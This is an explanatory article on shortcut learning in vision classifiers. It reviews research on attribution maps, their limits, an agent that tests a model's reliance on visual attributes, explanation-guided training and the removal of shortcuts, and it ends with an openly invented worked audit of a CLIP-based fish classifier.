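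Other evidence on the role of data is mixed. The spurious gaps that 89 models shared point to data, as does the similar robustness of caption matching and classification on ColoredCOCO. But *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that when two models represent one set of images similarly, the training objective is a central factor in whether they also do so for another set. Architecture and size seemed less important. Models with similar representations may still rely on different cues, but this result is hard to explain if the objective matters only through the choice of data.

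### One encoder, several readouts

Two systems that share a frozen encoder can still use different evidence, as Dreyer and colleagues found with CLIP's text prompts and linear classifiers. For this reason, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes how easily a classifier that uses a shortcut can be fitted to a fixed representation from whether training the whole network produces a decision rule that uses the shortcut.

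Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, examined how three readouts used one DINOv2 encoder. The readouts named the object in an image, outlined objects, or estimated how far away each part of the scene was. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the representation of each patch as a combination of at most eight concepts from a list of 32,000. They then calculated each concept's importance to a readout:

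importance of concept *i* = (average activity of *i*) × (d_i · w)

Here d_i is the concept's direction in the representation and *w* contains the readout's weights for one output. A concept with an average activity of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.4 has an importance of 0.2. If another readout gives no weight to that direction, the same concept has an importance of zero, however active it is.

The readouts used largely different concepts. All 50 of the most important concepts for outlining objects responded to edges and boundaries. The readout for estimating distance used perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine detail. The readout for naming objects used a wider range of concepts, including some for objects and their parts. The three readouts perform different tasks, so the experiment doesn't compare two ways of producing the same label.

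The readout for naming objects also used what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts. For a photograph of a rabbit, such a concept is active in the patches around the rabbit but not on it. This activity disappears when the researchers hide the rabbit, so it depends on the rabbit even though it appears in the background. A heat map of the concept could therefore wrongly suggest that the readout relies on grass.

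Different losses can also draw on different parts of one image within the same network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, studied a robot controller called Fast-WAM, which learns both to choose actions and to predict what the scene will look like next. They calculated how much each part of the image contributed to each loss *L*:

s(p) = Σ_c | V_pc × ∂L/∂V_pc |

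V_pc is the *c*-th number in the network's representation of image part *p*. The sum is large where the representation is active and a small change to it would alter the loss. In the early layers, the maps for the two losses were nearly the same. In the later layers, the map for actions concentrated on the robot's gripper and the object it was handling, while the map for prediction still covered the whole scene, including the background.

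The researchers then removed information about the future from the features that the action part of the network received. This changed the robot's actions less than repeating the calculation with different random noise did. Training the network to predict the future had put that information into the features, but the action part hardly used it.

Wang and colleagues next added a small set of layers to carry this information to the action part. They trained four versions of the controller, with and without the prediction loss and with and without the new layers. The backbone, training data and optimisation settings were the same. These are the success rates on simulated tasks with changes such as new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions:

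| | Action loss only | Action and prediction losses | Gain from the prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 46.3% | 51.5% | 5.2 points |
| With the new layers | 56.4% | 72.0% | 15.6 points |

Adding the prediction loss before the new layers improved the result by 5.2 points, while adding it after them improved the result by 15.6, out of a total gain of 25.7 points. The same loss helped three times as much when the network had a better way to use what it had learned, so there is no single answer to how much of the total gain came from the objective. Vision models that name objects could have the same problem, and an experiment with only one readout would not reveal it.

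## Auditing whether a model is right for the right reasons

An audit checks whether a model's correct answers rest on acceptable evidence. The evidence a model uses depends on its encoder, its readout and the photographs it receives, so an audit has to cover all three together. If a developer replaces CLIP's text prompts with a linear probe, or moves a fish classifier from anglers' snapshots to photographs taken at a market stall, the earlier audit no longer applies, even though the encoder's weights are the same.

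The encoder deserves attention because many models can share it. If an encoder gives two species the same representation, every readout will give them the same label. More often, an encoder represents an irrelevant cue so strongly that new readouts easily learn to use it. Kauffmann and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier, for example, inherited PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to printed marks. If fifty developers build on one encoder, all fifty products may share a weakness, and each developer's own test photographs may not reveal it. But testing the encoder alone can't show which products are affected, because that also depends on each readout.

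One way to locate a fault is to freeze the encoder and train a new readout on edited photographs in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) did this with two networks and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of helpful and misleading cues that causes the most errors. A bird classifier that started from an ImageNet encoder improved from 66.5% to 95.7% with a new readout, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The encoder already represented the birds well, so the fault lay mostly in the readout. A classifier of cats and dogs, trained from scratch on images with four planted shortcuts, reached only 19.0% with a new readout but 71.3% after full retraining, so the fault was in its encoder.

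Passing a test built from another model family's failures is weak evidence that a model is right for the right reasons. Researchers chose CounterAnimal's backgrounds, for instance, because one CLIP model did badly on them. Suppose ImageNet classifiers and CLIP models each rely on 20 misleading backgrounds, eight of which they share. A test of the classifiers' backgrounds would cover only eight of CLIP's 20, so a CLIP model could pass it and still fail on the other 12. Knowing the training objective helps an auditor choose further cues to test, such as printed words for CLIP. But it isn't enough to rule out reliance on any cue, because the carton watermark affected models trained with every objective.

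### Attribution and unknown shortcuts

Auditors can't intervene on a cue that nobody has thought of. Attribution maps might reveal one, but experiments with planted shortcuts show that people can easily miss a shortcut or report one the model doesn't use.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, all images of one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on this signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then assigned more than 85% of them to the class with the signal, the researchers classified it as spurious. In the normal networks used for comparison, fewer than 10% of the images switched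 to that class.

When the tag was in the image, the spurious networks' maps highlighted it. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the hand X-rays, the spurious networks averaged between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method, but the normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For the dogs, plain gradient maps gave the normal network a higher score (0.76) than the spurious one (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network relied on it. Background blur was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone who knew to look for it.

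Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who weren't warned about spurious signals gave a spurious model a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among those who were warned, the median was still 3 with attribution maps. The only group that clearly rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user has defined with example images.

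Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that attribution maps contain useful information that people can't see. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, using images of simple shapes. They trained a separate classifier to use the maps to tell the two groups apart. On maps from new networks, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy fell to between 59% and 69% when the image lacked the signal and belonged to a class unconnected with it.

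This classifier had learned from 70 networks known to rely on the signal. An auditor looking for an unknown cue has no such examples. The experiment therefore shows that the maps differ but doesn't provide a way to find a new shortcut.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods are complete, which means that their attributions φ_j add up to the difference between the model's output for an image *x* and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image:

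Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Both are also linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose an auditor uses such attributions to decide whether a model responds to changes in a feature near its present value. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity the chance of correctly finding none, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that:

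sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1. The theorem applies when the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of neural networks does, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes the auditor cares about.

A watermark can have the same attribution in two models that respond differently when it fades slightly. In one model, the score rises by 0.5 as the watermark's opacity goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays level up to full opacity at 1. In the other, the score stays level until 0.5, then rises steadily by 0.5. At full opacity, with a baseline of no watermark, the attribution is 0.5 for both models. Fading the watermark to 0.9 leaves the first model's score unchanged but lowers the second's by 0.1.

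In this example, the attribution equals the effect of removing the watermark completely. With two cues, a cue's attribution may not equal even the effect of removing it completely. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it detects a fish, hands or both, and 0 otherwise. For a photograph with both, SHAP gives each cue 0.5 relative to a baseline with neither, but removing only the hands leaves the output at 1.

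Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on three collections of small images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients identified the pixels a network was sensitive to about as well as random guessing, and simpler gradient methods did no better. The tests changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range. Auditors usually want to know about a larger region, such as a hand, and these results don't show that attribution maps are useless at that scale.

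Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly. For one feature, the chance of detecting a response with *n* random changes is at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the largest change to the feature, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and *L* is 1, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten pixels together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries to get a chance above 90%. Testing a chosen cue therefore takes few queries, but testing every possible combination of pixels would take too many to be practical.

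Attribution is still useful for suggesting cues to test. If a map wrongly highlights a tag, the auditor wastes one intervention. After BiLRP highlighted a logo on garbage trucks, Kauffmann and colleagues tested it by adding the logo to other photographs. Adebayo and colleagues recommend making maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue would support. Auditors can still miss a cue that the maps never show, such as blur.

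### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that automates the cycle of suggesting and testing cues. SAIA is a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that writes and runs short programs. Given a vision model and a concept such as "scientist", it can retrieve the real photographs that the vision model scores highest, generate new images from text, edit existing images and record the vision model's score for each.

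SAIA lists attributes that might raise the score and designs images to test them. Once it has settled on an explanation, a second language model describes 20 images of the object, ten with the suspected attribute, which should score high, and ten without it, which should score low. An image generator then produces them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA examines the exceptions and begins another round. In one run, it concluded that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings, then found that the highest scores went to images of a child interacting with the bear. Most runs ended after two to four rounds. Each round took 10 to 20 minutes, and the maximum of ten rounds cost about $3.

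The test of SAIA used 130 artificial models built to have 18 types of reliance, so the correct answers were known. Each model combined an object detector with a second model that lowered the score if an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, was missing. SAIA's explanations generally predicted the scores better from round to round, and by the end they predicted them better than explanations from three methods that did not revise their conclusions. GPT-4 also judged which explanation was closer to the truth. For models with strong reliance, it preferred SAIA's explanation to each competitor's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

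SAIA had more trouble with models that relied on two attributes. It found both in 80% of cases when a high score required both, but in only 20% when either was enough. Each figure comes from just five models. If a fish classifier accepts either hands or water as evidence, SAIA might stop after finding one of them.

The researchers used SAIA to test public models and found that CLIP gave pictures of scientists a higher similarity to the word "scientist" when the pictures showed a traditional laboratory. The object detector YOLOv8 gave higher scores to cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle, and it relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

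These findings concern scores, and a lower score doesn't always change the model's answer. A detector still reports a cyclist seen from the side if the score stays above the threshold. Generated images can also differ in ways that the description didn't specify. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues add that the language model's priors can limit which hypotheses it generates, and SAIA did do worse on models with unusual associations, such as an apron detector that responded only when men wore the apron. SAIA's conclusions are worth testing on edited real photographs.

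### Training a model to use the right evidence

If an audit finds a shortcut, the developer can try to train it away. Explanation-guided learning does this by adding a second term to the loss:

L = L_task + λ L_explanation

The first term is the usual loss. The second, weighted by λ, penalises differences between the model's attribution map and a region that a person has marked as the right evidence. Training may change the map more than it changes what the model relies on.

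In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this by placing pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planting one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label 95% of the time in the most extreme training sets but was random in the main test.

Some training methods either penalised attribution outside the clothing or rewarded attribution maps that matched its outline. They increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but increased accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Other methods used the same outlines to alter the training images. The best of these also trained the model on the clothing without its surroundings and improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The researchers chose each method's weight λ by its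 accuracy on the random-shortcut test, so all these accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance directly by subtracting accuracy on images with only the shortcut from accuracy on images with only the clothing. Training on isolated clothing shifted this difference most reliably towards the clothing, especially when the shortcut was a square or a strongly predictive background. It worked less well for the colour cast, which remains on the clothing after the background is removed.

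Guided training can also make maps less useful for a later audit. In one case, combining the methods improved accuracy, made the model rely more on the clothing and shifted the maps towards it, but the maps became worse at identifying which pixels affected the output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted more than the model's behaviour. After such training, a map that highlights the right object is weak evidence that the model relies on that object, because the loss rewarded such maps.

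*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains in accuracy with a different kind of map. The method searches for the image regions that best support the correct label on their own and whose removal most weakens that support. If the most important region lies outside the object's outline, the loss penalises the support it provides. A further term penalises extra support from lower-ranked regions outside the outline. On the Saliency-Bench dataset, the method raised a fine-tuned CLIP model's accuracy from 61.6% to 65.4%.

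Most of that gain doesn't seem to require attribution. When the researchers used the same outlines only to paste objects onto other backgrounds during training, accuracy reached 64.8%. On a second dataset, ImageNet-S, this simpler method scored 80.6%, compared with 79.8% for the attribution method. Averaged over both datasets and three architectures, the attribution method scored 1.3 points higher.

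These accuracies were measured on ordinary photographs, where backgrounds still help predict the label, so they don't show whether reliance on backgrounds fell. Chen, Sun and colleagues caution that overlap between a map and an object doesn't prove that the model relies on the object.

### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

When a model relies on several shortcuts, removing one can make it worse on some images. Li and colleagues, who discovered the carton watermark, compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, a common way to reduce reliance on texture. Its accuracy on cartons rose 52 points when the watermark was present, compared with 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50. This example is suggestive at best, because the difference amounts to only six photographs and the watermark lowered overall accuracy less for the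 network trained on altered textures than for the ordinary one.

In Alavi's experiment with birds, the background agreed with the type of bird in 95% of the training photographs and a watermark agreed in 90%. Retraining the network on images with random backgrounds lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs in which only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs in which only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, to 85.8% with random watermarks and to 98.2% with both.

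Alavi explains this with a simple linear model, in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the score for the correct label:

margin = s_object + Σ (shortcuts that agree) − Σ (shortcuts that mislead)

The margin is the contribution of the fish itself, plus that of each shortcut present in the image, minus that of each shortcut absent. Shortcuts the developer has removed don't count, and the answer is correct if the margin is above zero. Suppose the fish contributes 2.0, water 2.5 and hands 1.5. For a fish held in someone's hands away from water, the margin is 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1.0, so the answer is correct. After the developer removes the model's reliance on hands, the margin falls to 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong. For a fish with neither hands nor water, the same change raises the margin from −2.0 to −0.5, which is still wrong. Removing both shortcuts gives every fish a margin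 of 2.0.

In this model, accuracy drops after the fix because the hands no longer offset the misleading background, not because the network uses water more. A drop in accuracy after a fix therefore doesn't prove that reliance has moved to another cue. To find out whether it has, an auditor has to measure the network's reliance on water before and after the fix.

The effect can be much larger with more shortcuts. When Alavi planted eight and removed four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images in which only the remaining four were misleading. A test limited to the removed shortcuts would have missed this. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly criticizes common evaluations for checking whether a model avoids known shortcuts but not whether it uses meaningful features instead. It also describes removing shortcuts from pretrained and fine-tuned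 models as an unsolved problem.

### A worked audit of a fish classifier

Suppose a food agency wants to catch traders who sell one species of fish as another. Its developers freeze a CLIP encoder and train a linear probe on web photographs of tench and carp. Inspectors will photograph fish on market stalls, usually on ice and next to a price tag. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditors first write down what the label means. "Tench" must describe the fish, regardless of what is written on the tag. They then list cues that might affect the answer. CLIP's objective favours anything that appears in captions, so the list includes printed words, faces, logos and places. They add hands and grass because anglers appear with tench more often than with carp in the probe's training photographs. Before anyone sees the results, the agency also sets a minimum accuracy of 88% for every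 group of photographs.

Next, the auditors make attribution maps for 200 photographs, including some the model misclassified and some that contain the suspected cues. Each map shows which regions contribute to the difference between the "tench" and "carp" scores, rather than to either score alone. The auditors don't apply the readout directly to CLIP's image patches because that tends to produce inverted maps. The maps highlight tags, hands, and a blue crate that nobody had listed. The auditors add the crate to the list of suspected cues, along with blur and camera differences, which a map might not reveal.

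They then edit 500 market photographs of carp, changing one cue at a time. For comparison, they also make a harmless edit of the same kind. This matters because any edit can disturb a model a little. When Alavi compared suspected cues with simple changes such as flips and crops, the procedure wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 irrelevant edits. With comparison edits of the same kind, it confirmed none. Here are some of the auditors' results:

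| Edit | Average rise in "tench" score | Labels changed to "tench" |
|---|---|---|
| Species on the tag changed to "tench" | 1.8 | 14% |
| Price on the tag changed | 0.1 | 1% |
| Hand added | 0.8 | 2% |
| Grass added | 0.7 | 2% |
| Hand and grass added | 1.5 | 11% |
| Blue crate changed to green | 0.1 | 1% |

The word on the tag has a large effect, and the crate turned out not to matter. The hand and the grass each change few labels on their own, but their effects on the scores show that both matter. In Alavi's network with eight shortcuts, a test that counted changed labels likewise found none in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight. This audit can set aside the grass because market stalls don't have any, but not the hand, since traders often hold up a fish for the inspector.

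The auditors now compare unedited market photographs of correctly and wrongly tagged fish, using species confirmed by a biologist. The classifier is right for 96% of fish with correct tags but only 71% of fish with wrong ones. If 5% of tags are wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 71%, or about 94.8%. Despite this high overall accuracy, the classifier misidentifies 29% of the wrongly tagged fish, which are the ones the agency wants to find. With 200 wrongly tagged photographs, the margin of error is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the 25-point gap.

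To find the source, the developers train the same kind of probe on DINOv2's representations of the same web photographs. The DINOv2 probe is 87% accurate on wrongly tagged fish, but adding a hand affects both probes about equally. This suggests that the tag problem comes from the CLIP encoder, while the hand problem comes from the labelled photographs that both probes share. The comparison doesn't prove that the caption loss causes the tag problem, because the two encoders also learned from different images.

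Switching to DINOv2 would still leave the classifier below the 88% minimum, so the developers keep CLIP and crop out the tag before the image reaches the encoder. Accuracy on wrongly tagged fish rises to 91%. But accuracy on correctly tagged carp in a trader's hand falls from 93% to 84%, so the classifier fails again, now on a different group. The word "carp" had helped the classifier overcome the misleading cue from the hand.

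The developers therefore train a new probe on photographs in which hands are equally common with both species. They create some of these by editing, and a person checks a sample to confirm the edits haven't altered the fish. Such errors can greatly reduce accuracy. In Alavi's bird experiment, with only the background randomised, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edited images showed the wrong type of bird for their label.

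With the new probe, every group scores at least 90% on market photographs the auditors have not used before. The agency approves the classifier for photographs of tench and carp on market stalls, with the tag cropped out. If the agency later changes the encoder, retrains the probe or sends inspectors to photograph fish on boats, the auditors must repeat the tests.
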